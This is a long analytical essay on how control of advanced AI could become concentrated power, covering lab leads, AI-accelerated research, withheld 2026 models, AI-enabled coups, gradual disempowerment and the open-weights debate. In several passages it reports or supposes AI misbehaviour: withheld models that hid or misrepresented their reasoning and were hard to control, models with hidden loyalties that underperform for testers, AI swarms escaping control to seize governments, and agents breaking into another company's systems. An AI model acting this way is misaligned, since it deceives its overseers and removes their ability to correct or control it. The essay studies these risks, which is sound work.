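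Kokotajlo compared two projects that keep all their ideas secret to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If most new ideas are public, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance still grows slightly, but the lead in seconds shrinks sharply. He concluded that a leader responsible for only a small part of overall progress would struggle to keep a long lead in time.

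He still thought that doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give a single company a decisive advantage. He also conceded to a commenter that the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas after all. If so, the growing distance between the cars matters more than the three seconds, and his correction is weaker.

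The review also listed lost income as a reason the leader might fall back, since a project that doesn't sell its innovations may lose to projects that do. Controlled release weakens this objection because it brings in money while limiting what rivals learn. Christiano thought a major power could pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he didn't think a company could.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) is a speculative essay, by a research group that studies advanced AI, about whether a country could become dominant without war. Economies have mostly grown *exponentially*, by a similar percentage each year, which leaves their relative sizes unchanged. But if AI and robots could do all the work, a country could use its output to build more of them, and they would produce more output. Its growth rate might then rise as its economy grew.

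Suppose one economy is worth 100 and grows 5% a year, another is worth 50 and grows 2.5%, and each one's growth rate rises in proportion to its size. After ten years they are worth 200 and 67. After eighteen, they are worth 1,000 and 91. The smaller economy is nevertheless exactly twenty years behind throughout, like the second car. (The formula makes the larger economy infinite in year 20, so it can describe only a stage of growth.)

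Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if the other countries traded among themselves, they would form a larger economy and grow faster. A country would therefore need more than half of world output to outgrow the others. Forethought thinks the leader in AI might reach that share, because Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half. Cutting off trade would hurt at first, since no country makes every part of its own computer chips, but a country that expects its economy to double every year might accept that.

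Copying gets more weight in the essay than any other objection. Countries can grow quickly by adopting technologies invented elsewhere, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. Rivals can buy a robot and take it apart, or train their models on answers from an AI service. American AI companies would also compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are, so factories outside the United States might build most of the new machines.

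If the American government banned those sales, the country would be poorer but have a larger share of the world economy. This is the same trade-off between income and leakage as in the simple model, but for a country instead of a company. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

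A single company would find this harder. A Forethought essay imagines one that automates AI research first, buys most of the world's AI chips and acquires $1 trillion worth of machines. If those machines doubled in number every month for nine months, they would be worth $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital in the rest of the world. But the essay estimates that machines would initially take about a year to double, so after nine months the company's machines would be worth less than $2 trillion. A later note calls a faster doubling time more plausible, if AI research had already accelerated sharply.

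### AI that speeds up AI research

A company whose AI models help to build their successors could raise its own pace, *g*, without outside help. The effect on its lead depends on who else can use the models. In the simple model with *k* = 2, suppose an AI research assistant doubles the leader's pace from 3.5 to 7 doublings a year. If the leader keeps the assistant to itself, the time lag grows from 3.4 to 4.7 months. If it sells access and the follower's own pace also doubles, from 1.5 to 3, the lag stays at 3.4 months. The capability ratio rises in both cases, to 6.7 if the leader keeps the assistant to itself and to 4 if it sells access.

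In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The company used internal records, including staff messages, to rate the work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February, which means it can complete most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude leads or collaborates with people in over 90% of the work, and it is not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

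The index measures who does the work, not how fast the company progresses. If AI writes code almost instantly but people still have to check it, the checking limits the pace. If a project takes five weeks of coding and five weeks of other work, cutting the coding time to zero would only make the project twice as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human review had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

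Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to work out when this help from AI would make progress accelerate without more researchers or computing power. They looked for a feedback loop in which better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models make research more productive, and more productive research finds better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of these three links multiply to more than one.

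They could estimate two of the links. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year, so they put the return on research at 1. They also used an estimate from earlier studies that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 0.065 points. For the product to exceed one, each extra point on the index would then have to make research about 15% more productive.

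Cunningham and colleagues used engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work to estimate that the actual figure had been around 9% since coding agents appeared. The product is then about 0.6. Roughly, each improvement leads to another 0.6 times as large, so the effects fade. The researchers think the loop is getting stronger, however, and do not rule out that progress will soon start to accelerate by itself.

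This result depends heavily on uncertain numbers. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, counting improvements at every stage of development. Using that estimate in the same formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the estimated 9% already exceeds. However, OpenAI said that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, the return on them is lower and the threshold is higher.

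The 9% figure is also weak, because it relies on engineers' estimates of their own productivity. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's staff reported roughly fourfold gains with Mythos Preview. AI companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour, but Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the share that goes to AI labour.

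An acceleration could also stop soon after it starts. AI is likely to help most with tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making existing code run faster. A program that already uses half of a chip's computing power can at most become twice as fast. If other parts of the work don't improve, they will slow the rest, and Cunningham and colleagues expect a "growth spurt" instead of lasting acceleration. AI could also get much better at improving algorithms but not at most other work. A company with such an AI might have a huge lead on research tests and a modest one everywhere else.

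Outsiders may not notice when AI self-improvement starts to compound. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a measure, similar to an epidemic's reproduction number, that compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further progress gets harder. Improvements build on each other once this number exceeds one, which can happen before anybody sees progress accelerate. Fast progress can also have other causes, such as more spending. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies.

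Outside checks of that evidence lag behind the models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined Anthropic's account of the risks from automated research in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR had no complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence, but noted that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI research is fully automated. The review covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models, not Mythos Preview.

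### The withheld models of November 2026

Companies may already be using much stronger models than the ones they sell. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, because internal tests had shown the models were difficult or impossible to control. Some of the most capable models hid their reasoning or gave misleading accounts of it.

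According to the sources, some people wanted companies to stop releasing their most advanced models and use them only internally, with outsiders getting access through products for business, science and mathematics. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company is also responsible for how it uses its own models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had already delayed the first stage of a recent model's training to improve security. As quoted by Axios, neither spokesperson disputed that the unreleased models were much stronger.

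There is some public evidence that they are. Mills pointed out that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model had helped to produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. However, checking an answer in mathematics is often easier than finding it, which makes the field well suited to reinforcement learning. A model could be far ahead in mathematics and much less so at running a business or persuading voters.

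The sources' claims are harder to weigh. Employees who fear a model have reason to stress its power, and those who own shares in the company may gain if it seems far ahead. Two dozen people are unlikely to have invented the same story, but "far more powerful" could mean a lead of a few months on some tests or something much larger. Daily Sabah repeated the claims the same day but relied on Axios, so its report adds no independent support.

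A large gap between a company's internal and public models also doesn't mean it has a large lead over its rivals. If Anthropic and OpenAI have equally strong withheld models, neither is ahead of the other, though both are ahead of everyone else. Their customers, and the developers of open-weight models who learn from public ones, could fall further behind while the two companies stayed close to each other. Epoch AI's index would not show this growing gap because it leaves out most unreleased models.

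A company that withholds its best model but still sells older ones can keep much of its income while reducing leakage. Suppose this lowers *k* from 2 to 1 in the simple model, with *g* still at 3.5 and *h* at 1.5. The capability ratio would eventually rise from 2 to 4 and the time lag from 3.4 to 6.9 months, though after half a year the ratio would be only about 2.6. A company that stopped selling altogether would lose income, and its former customers would have more reason to fund a rival.

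Nobody outside the companies can yet put real numbers into such a calculation. By late November, no independent body had published a comparison of the withheld models with the public ones. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reported in September that Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to its employees'. To measure the lead, the evaluators would need to test the withheld models on the same tasks as the public ones, and someone would have to do the same at OpenAI.

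## How control of access could become lasting political power

Even if a company's withheld model were years ahead of all others, the company couldn't arrest anyone, collect taxes or command an army. Rulers have always needed large numbers of people to do these things, and those people can refuse.

In *These Parchment Barriers* (September 2026), Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing only for himself, describes how rulers depend on other people. Soldiers and police apply force, officials run the state, and taxes on ordinary people's work pay for both. Ball cites the philosopher David Hume, who thought rulers had only opinion to support them. Ball fears this will stop being true if machines replace soldiers and police, software replaces much of the bureaucracy, and the state is funded by the output of data centres.

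Armies depend on cooperation more than their discipline suggests. Stefan Torges explained in Forethought's newsletter, *ForeWord*, that an order to capture an island reaches the troops as many smaller orders, each of which somebody has to carry out. Soldiers must generally obey, but they can question an order that makes no sense in their situation, delay a reckless one, and refuse one that is plainly illegal. This limited room for judgement can be enough to keep a corrupt commander from moving the whole force.

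Power is also spread across many countries and organisations, though very unevenly. *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. Yet no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%. An AI company that wanted to rule would have to win over the people who now hold power or find a way to do without them.

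### Loyal machines and hidden loyalties

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examined how a small group, or even one person, might use AI to seize power without broad human support. It considered AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, persuasion, weapons design and cyber offence, far beyond the systems of the time. It identified three risk factors: an AI workforce loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to capabilities that help someone seize power.

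A loyal AI workforce could come about without anybody planning a coup. In one scenario, an army replaces soldiers with robots while tension with a rival power is rising. The head of state argues that the robots should obey the commander-in-chief, and nobody wants to delay. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which takes priority. Years later, the robots might carry out an illegal order that human soldiers would have refused.

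Developers can't fully solve this by telling AI to obey the law. In October 2026, Davidson described some hard cases in Forethought's newsletter. In one, a general orders an AI that commands an automated corps to occupy the US Capitol. He shows it a genuine but badly reasoned memo from the Justice Department office whose legal opinions bind the executive branch. The AI may be helping to overthrow the government if it obeys, but refusing would mean putting its own legal judgement above that of the official authority. In another case, an AI receives a lawful order to put all of a country's automated forces under the control of one terminal. Anyone at that terminal, including a thief, could then command the entire military.

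An AI system with a hidden loyalty appears to serve one institution while working for somebody else. Researchers have already built simple models that conceal their aims until they can act on them. In 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to give a prominent model a hidden loyalty without anyone noticing, because it took a lot of technical work and the deception was easy to discover. That could change once AI does most AI research. A chief executive could have the company's AI do the work without telling any employee, and each generation of models could pass the loyalty on to the next. Detection methods will improve too, but auditors may have to rely on weaker AI than the company they are auditing.

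### Exclusive access

Exclusive access is the risk factor most closely tied to controlled release. It can arise while the army and the civil service are still entirely human. Davidson and colleagues expected access to become more concentrated both between AI projects and within them.

Fewer projects may be able to compete as each generation of models costs more to train. The first project to automate its own research may widen its lead over the others, and a government may merge several projects to keep the technology from terrorists or rival states. A project with a long lead could protect it by buying up chips, lobbying to restrict competitors or even sabotaging them.

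Concentration of power inside a project is harder to see from outside. Staff at AI companies have often had access to new models months before the public, with few of the safeguards. As models become more dangerous, a company has good reason to take this access away from most employees. Once AI does the research, the company also no longer needs to give many researchers access. But the chief executive may be exempt from these restrictions, and could demand an unmonitored version on the grounds that monitoring slows the work or creates legal risk. A head of state could demand one on national security grounds.

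The hypothetical company with three versions of its model might cut the number of people who can use the strongest one from two thousand to five. Customers would not notice, because their versions would stay the same. When Davidson and colleagues wrote, companies did not have to publicly disclose what their internal models could do. Restrictions that keep a capability from criminals can therefore also leave fewer people able to warn about its misuse.

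Those five people would have an enormous staff of AI systems. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a model as capable as a human expert. Some copies could work as political strategists and lawyers, looking for weaknesses in constitutional safeguards. Others could write propaganda, or design weapons without human engineers who might alert the authorities. If the group had a large enough lead in cyber offence, it might also take control of the armed forces' existing autonomous weapons.

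The people who control the technology would not need a decisive strategic advantage over the rest of the world to seize power at home. Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A lead too small to defeat a foreign power might still be enough to paralyse a government at home for a few days.

Nobody knows when AI will be capable of this. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, thinks that as early as 2027 a swarm of AI systems could try to overthrow a government and might succeed. He is warning about AI that has escaped human control, but the advantages he lists, including hacking, persuasion, robots and new weapons, would be just as useful to human plotters.

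Exclusive access also makes the other two risk factors worse. A head of state with the best AI advisers could ask them how to get the army to accept machines loyal to one leader, and whether the machines already in service would support a coup. A chief executive with the best research AI could build in hidden loyalties that other people's tools would miss. Hidden loyalties can also make access more exclusive. A secretly loyal model could perform badly for everyone except its master, even the people who test it, and could give the master's opponents poor advice.

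A company could also become extremely powerful while sharing its best model. Governing Transformative AI's *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* includes the case of a developer that makes its systems widely available but captures almost all of the economic benefit. If every other business had to pay that developer, wide access would give people little protection from its power.

### From a restricted release to a seizure of power

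One of many routes the hypothetical company could take to political power begins when it decides that its newest model is too dangerous to sell and lets only its own staff use it. Some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI were recommending such a policy in November 2026. The staff know how strong the model is, as do any outside evaluators the company has let in. The government could intervene, but few officials would want to force the release of a dangerous model. This first step is hard to prevent because withholding the model may well be the right decision.

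Next, the company reduces the number of employees with full access, again for sensible security reasons, and AI takes over their research. The chief executive keeps a version of the AI without filters or logs. The engineers who run the access system would probably notice. They could object, resign or tell the board, which could insist on logging. But as AI takes over more of the engineers' work, a threat to resign has less effect.

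The chief executive then asks the model which politicians to support, and has it draft safety rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow and write the public arguments for those rules. Most of this is legal and looks like ordinary lobbying. Journalists and election regulators can trace the spending, but they can't tell that the plans came from a model nobody else has. Legislators, courts and voters can still stop the company at this point if they see a reason to.

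A government and its armed forces could come to depend on a company's models that carry a hidden loyalty to its chief executive. Procurement officials would test the models before buying them, but if the company is far ahead, its own AI may be the only system good enough to inspect them. A competitor with a comparable model would have a better chance of finding the hidden loyalty, and the government could refuse to rely on a single supplier.

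Finally, during a crisis such as a disputed election, the chief executive gives illegal orders and the machines carry them out. Everyone can see what is happening by now, but only forces that don't depend on the company's systems could stop it. Many institutions could have stopped the company at the beginning, but they had little reason to.

The five conditions are not independent, so they are more likely to all hold than they may seem. As an invented example, if the chief executive had an even chance of getting past each of the five steps, the chance of getting past all of them would be about 3%. If success at the first two steps raised the chance at each later one to 80%, perhaps because nobody else could now inspect the models, the total would be about 13%. The early steps matter so much because they can make the later ones easier.

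### An estimate of the odds

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, published under the name nonplus on 26 November 2026 and also in Forethought's newsletter, estimates probabilities for routes of this kind. It gives a probability of about 23% that a group of fewer than 25 people ends up controlling the future, assuming that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. For someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that both assumptions hold, these routes therefore add about 11.5 percentage points to the overall risk.

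Most of the 23% involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government who allies with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, or roughly a third of the total.

According to nonplus, the ranges are wide and the figures mix gut estimates with a simple model. The model's inputs are themselves more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can keep guesses consistent with each other, but it can't make them more accurate than the judgement behind them.

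### Governments, rivals and forecasts

The company figure is fairly low mainly because nonplus expects a government to notice when one of its own companies is gaining too much power, and to be able to stop it. The suspension of Anthropic's two newest models in June 2026 supports this view, but in that case officials knew about the models and Anthropic obeyed. Officials can't stop a company from doing something they don't know about, and they may hesitate if their own agencies depend on its models.

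Companies can also gain influence over the people who are supposed to control them. Mukunda compares AI companies with the British East India Company in *AI компаниите се борят за властта на правителствата*, a Bloomberg column in Bulgarian translation. The East India Company collected taxes, ran courts and had an army of about 260,000, twice the size of Britain's. In the 1770s, almost a quarter of the members of the House of Commons owned its shares or received money from it. Britain nationalised the company only after the Indian uprising of 1857, when the company had ruled much of India for about a century.

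The example partly supports the objection, since the state eventually won and the company never came close to ruling Britain. But a government may be able to stop a company long before it chooses to, and in this case the delay was terrible for Indians. The company raised taxes in Bengal during a famine in 1769 and 1770 that killed at least a million people.

A government strong enough to stop any AI company is also strong enough to take one over or make a deal with it. Its strength therefore lowers the risk from company leaders acting alone more than it lowers the total risk that someone turns control of access into lasting political power.

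Another reason for doubt is that exclusive access may not last long, since several companies have similar models. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) reported on a show of hands that Daniel Kokotajlo held among about a hundred people, some 40% of them from leading AI companies. He asked how far ahead of its rivals a company would be when it had fully automated its AI research. The typical answer was about three months, and the audience expected the company to give up only a third of that lead to develop its AI more safely.

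Close rivals would make a coup harder. A government could use one company's model to look for hidden loyalties in another's, and it would not have to rely on the plotters' company for defence. Davidson and colleagues agree that the risk is much higher with a single leading project. But a three-month lead could mean a large gap in capability once AI speeds up research. Rivals would also help less if they all withheld their best models, because giving full access to five people at each of three companies would still limit it to fifteen people.

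Foreign rivals offer even less protection against a coup at home. In an October post for Forethought, Avi Parrack estimated that the United States led China by only a few months in AI research but had about nine times as much computing power. China might be able to stop an American dictator from ruling the world, but it would have little reason to restore American democracy.

A more basic objection is that nobody has a track record of forecasting events like these. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* criticises seemingly precise probabilities of AI catastrophe and argues that people should examine the pathways and assumptions behind the numbers. It was written by veterans of environmental debates who claim no special knowledge of AI. They are right that a figure like 23% can look more scientific than it is, because there are no past cases of superintelligence from which to calculate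 a rate.

Readers can still assess the pathways without the number, because most of the scenario's claims are about ordinary institutions and can be checked one at a time. For example, they can check whether a board logs the chief executive's use of the strongest model, or whether an army has more than one supplier. The ranking of routes may also be more useful than the 23% total, although it rests on the same author's judgement. Readers who distrust the total can still use the ranking to ask whether plans to restrain AI companies pay enough attention to heads of government.

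### What the Mythos case shows

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to give Mythos Preview only to chosen defenders is the closest real example of exclusive access. For a time, a private company decided who could protect themselves with a capability that mattered to national security, and no law specified whom it should choose. The company's reasons may have been good, but a company with worse reasons could have made the same decision.

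In Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*, written that April, the economist Noah Smith described Mythos as a possible source of lasting economic power. If attackers use a very strong model, defenders probably need one at least as good, so both sides may have to keep buying the best model available. That would favour the one or two leading companies. Smith also acknowledged that other companies might catch up if progress slowed, which would drive down profits.

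The case is much weaker evidence that a company could seize political power. Mythos stood out in only one of the four fields that Davidson and colleagues emphasised. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also made a large leap in April, so Anthropic was not alone for long. Sharing Mythos with defenders also made any attack with it less likely to succeed. Nobody has shown that Anthropic used Mythos to gain influence over the government, which cut off the next version in June. The case shows that the first step of the scenario can happen, at least temporarily, but provides almost no evidence about the later steps.

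### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also need people's work and thought, so they can't neglect people for long.

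The second reason is that people influence what the economy produces by spending what they earn from work, which is easy to overlook because it has always been true. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas work for pay, and because the buyer has earned money too. Wages and other payments for work have made up around 60% of US output for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of output. If AI does the work instead, most people lose their main source of income and much of that influence.

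Control of access could become lasting political power even if nobody wants it to. A company that insists on human supervision may lose business to one that lets AI make faster decisions. Employers and students stop investing in skills that machines will soon have, which makes people less useful even before the machines arrive. A state that relies on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, and companies that benefit from automation can spend their profits lobbying the state to allow more of it. Each of these changes makes the others harder to resist.

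People might become richer while this happens. If an economy grew to four times its size and workers' share of income fell from 60% to 20%, their total income would rise by a third. But producers would respond less to what workers wanted, because workers would have a smaller share of the economy's income. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs.

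One reply is that AI can make most decisions without harming people as long as people still own the machines and spend the profits. On this view, the outcome depends on who owns them. People keep their influence without working if ownership is widespread, but if a few people own almost everything, the result is another form of concentrated power. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that ownership would be enough, because AI may work too fast and on too large a scale for owners to supervise it. They also think AI systems could each do what their designers intended and together still produce a society nobody wanted.

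*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms in such accounts and points to their shared assumption that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. This assumption may be wrong, because mass unemployment could reduce demand for what AI companies sell, or cause enough unrest that governments halt the process. The loss of influence might then stop itself before it became complete.

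A coup involves illegal orders and plotters whom investigators can catch, but gradual disempowerment could consist entirely of reasonable, legal decisions that many people make separately. Selling access to everyone makes it less exclusive, but may also help businesses replace workers sooner.

An outcome between the two is also possible. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described an America that still holds elections, in which people vote for whoever offers them the most money and are content because they are getting rich. In this scenario nobody stages a coup, but a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes what people believe.

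### What would make it permanent

Both dangers would be less serious if people could undo the damage later. Many dictatorships have ended, usually because the ruler depended on other people or could not keep out foreign enemies. The table, which mostly follows Davidson and colleagues, shows how advanced AI could change this.

| What can end a ruler's power today | How advanced AI could prevent it |
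|---|---|
| Soldiers and police refuse orders | Machines loyal to the ruler do their work |
| Workers strike or stop paying taxes | Machines keep up production and provide the revenue |
| Close allies change sides | The ruler no longer needs allies and can replace them |
| The ruler dies | AI systems continue to pursue the ruler's goals |
| A foreign power intervenes | Rapid AI progress leaves other countries too far behind |

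A ruler would not gain all these protections at once. Someone who seized power before robots could do most physical work would still need people to run power stations, ports and chip factories. Those people could strike, so for some years a coup might succeed without becoming permanent. Potential accomplices would also have a reason to refuse if they recognised before the coup that a ruler who can replace every human supporter may discard the generals and officials who helped.

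Some safeguards against coups could protect a ruler who had already carried one out. Torges's Forethought article examines how states protect nuclear weapons and what armies could copy for AI. Secret codes ensure that weapons respond only to genuine orders, and separate systems prevent one hacked or disloyal unit from compromising the rest. Other rules require a second person's agreement or let subordinates refuse illegal orders. Commanders tend to welcome the codes and the separation, which protect their control, and to resist rules that limit them. If an army adopted only the measures its commanders liked, someone who took over the top position would control a force that rebels could hardly turn against its new leader.

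Foreign powers may be the hardest check to remove. Jordan Stone, also writing for Forethought, considered an extreme scenario in which one country shoots down everyone else's rockets as they launch and uses the resources of space to outgrow the rest of the world. The first interceptors would cost about $150 billion to $390 billion, which the United States could afford, but rivals could overwhelm or destroy them, or threaten war on Earth. Stone estimated about a 5% chance that a lead in space would become a decisive strategic advantage, and about an 85% chance that it would be large but recoverable. These are rough judgements too, but they suggest that even a large lead need not be permanent.

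One dissenting paper, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), suggests that permanent power might be a good thing. It accepts that powerful people have often become worse, but attributes this to competition for power. A moderately decent person whose position was completely secure would have no rivals to fear and might become kinder over time. Concentrating power as much as possible could then be the safest choice. But no human ruler has ever been that secure, so history can't settle the question, and if the secure ruler turned out to be cruel, nobody could replace them.

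A gradual loss of influence could become permanent even if no ruler enforced it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments and economies that failed to meet people's basic needs have eventually collapsed, because they relied on people. A society that ran on AI could ignore those needs and keep working. People who wanted to change course might still be able to vote, but they would no longer have the income to fund a movement, the ability to strike, or the skills to run things themselves. AI might also give the state so much influence over culture that people would find it hard to organise. Acting would be much easier while employers still needed workers and governments still needed their taxes, but at that stage most people might be getting richer and see little reason to object.

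## Wider release as a remedy

If a few people are dangerous because nobody else can use their technology, an obvious remedy is to let more people use it. People who call for wider release of AI may want a holder to publish its model's weights, to open its hosted service to everyone, or to release new models to the public sooner after it starts using them itself.

The hypothetical company with three versions of its model could put the staff version online for anyone to download. It could stop vetting customers and let them all use the version without the cyber filter. Or it could offer customers each new model one month, instead of six, after its staff start using it.

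| Remedy | Can the holder still observe use? | What happens to its income? | Can it still withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the weights | No | It probably falls, because other companies can host the same model | No |
| Opening a hosted service to everyone | Yes, but it knows less about who is asking | It probably rises | Yes |
| Shortening the delay | Yes, if the model stays on its servers | It arrives sooner | Yes, if the model stays on its servers |

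The holder loses its power over people who already use the technology only if it publishes the weights. If a hosted service is open to everyone, the holder no longer picks its customers, but it can still cut them all off, and so can its government. Shortening the delay before release also leaves that power in place, but it gives insiders less time with a capability that nobody outside has.

### The case for publishing weights

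Jeremy Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) made an early version of the argument. Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, was responding to proposals that governments license the development of the most powerful models. He compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that people will never use it to cause harm. He argued that a company required to guarantee this could offer only a narrow service, such as a chat window, and would have to keep the full model to itself.

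The company's staff can then fine-tune the full model, study its weights and use it to build the next one, so they improve faster than people who have only the chat window. Howard feared a world of "haves" and "have-nots", in which the haves would include criminals who had stolen the weights. He wanted governments to regulate harmful uses of AI instead of its development. Regulating use works best when the authorities can find the person responsible and punishing them afterwards is enough, which it wouldn't be after a pandemic.

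Howard hoped that volunteers could train open models by linking their gaming computers over the internet. Open-weight models did come within months of the best ones, but mostly because well-funded companies trained them. GPT-4 may have cost about $100 million to train. By July 2026, Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* put the full cost of training a new version of a leading model in the billions of dollars.

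Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, warned of a "permissioned frontier", where researchers need a few companies' consent to work with the best AI. His example was an Anthropic policy under which users who seemed to be training competing models could secretly be given worse answers. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers complained. Konwinski thought the bigger problem was that the company had assumed it had the right to make that decision.

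On 24 July, twenty-five companies and other organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the release of Kimi K3 prompted the campaign. The Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers.

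The signatories argued that open weights create competition among model developers, chip makers and cloud services, and that customers who can run a model themselves aren't locked in to one supplier. They also argued that a few closed models would be single points of failure, and that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. They accepted that a developer can't control published weights, but said prohibition was the wrong response.

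An event earlier that month supports them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and the safeguards on leading models blocked the security team's requests for help analysing the attack. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* reports that the team finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own servers. A verified-access programme might also have helped, but only if the team had already joined, whereas it could use a downloaded model without anyone's permission.

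More than 270 companies and organisations had signed the letter by 3 August. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX were among them, but Anthropic was not. OpenAI's signature was a little surprising, because Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described the two companies as allies on the issue two days before the letter came out. But OpenAI gave up little by signing, since the letter doesn't commit anyone to publish a model.

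Many signatories also stood to gain. Forlini (2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*) pointed out that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and that some of its biggest customers are developing their own chips. Replit builds products on other companies' models, so it benefits when those models are cheap. OpenAI may have worried about the government deciding which models companies can offer. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, and Anthropic, which earns its money from closed models, has an interest on the other side.

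### The case against publishing weights

Even developers of open models accept much of the case against open release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes release as "one-directional", because a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. The framework is a joint project of the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, which publishes the GLM models.

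They point out that one person who trains the safeguards out of a model can pass the altered copy to many criminals. Honest users can also weaken the safeguards by accident when they fine-tune a model on harmless data. The host of a closed model can fix a flaw for everyone at once, whereas a fix for an open model helps only the people who install it. However, Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes people more likely to lose control of AI.

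Licences don't solve this problem. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Chinese military researchers used Meta's models although the licence forbade it. Developers can at least make a model resistant to misuse at release. In 2025 CAISI, the American testing body, found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common tricks, compared with 8% for American models. But OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss resisted hijacking attempts at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so open-weight models aren't necessarily vulnerable at release.

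Dario Amodei replied to the letter on 27 July in a post for Anthropic. He opposed a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous abilities "a public good". He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop criminals. But he rejected the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon quickly, while a defence would take years. He wanted compulsory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

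Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported in August that the American government's new voluntary review of advanced models would exempt American companies' open-weight models. The exemption is strange because officials who find a problem after release can ask a company to switch off a hosted model, but the company can't switch off weights it has published. The exemption makes more sense if American open-weight models are too far behind the best models to be very dangerous, but then they are also a weaker check on the companies that hold the best ones.

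### Whether published weights disperse power

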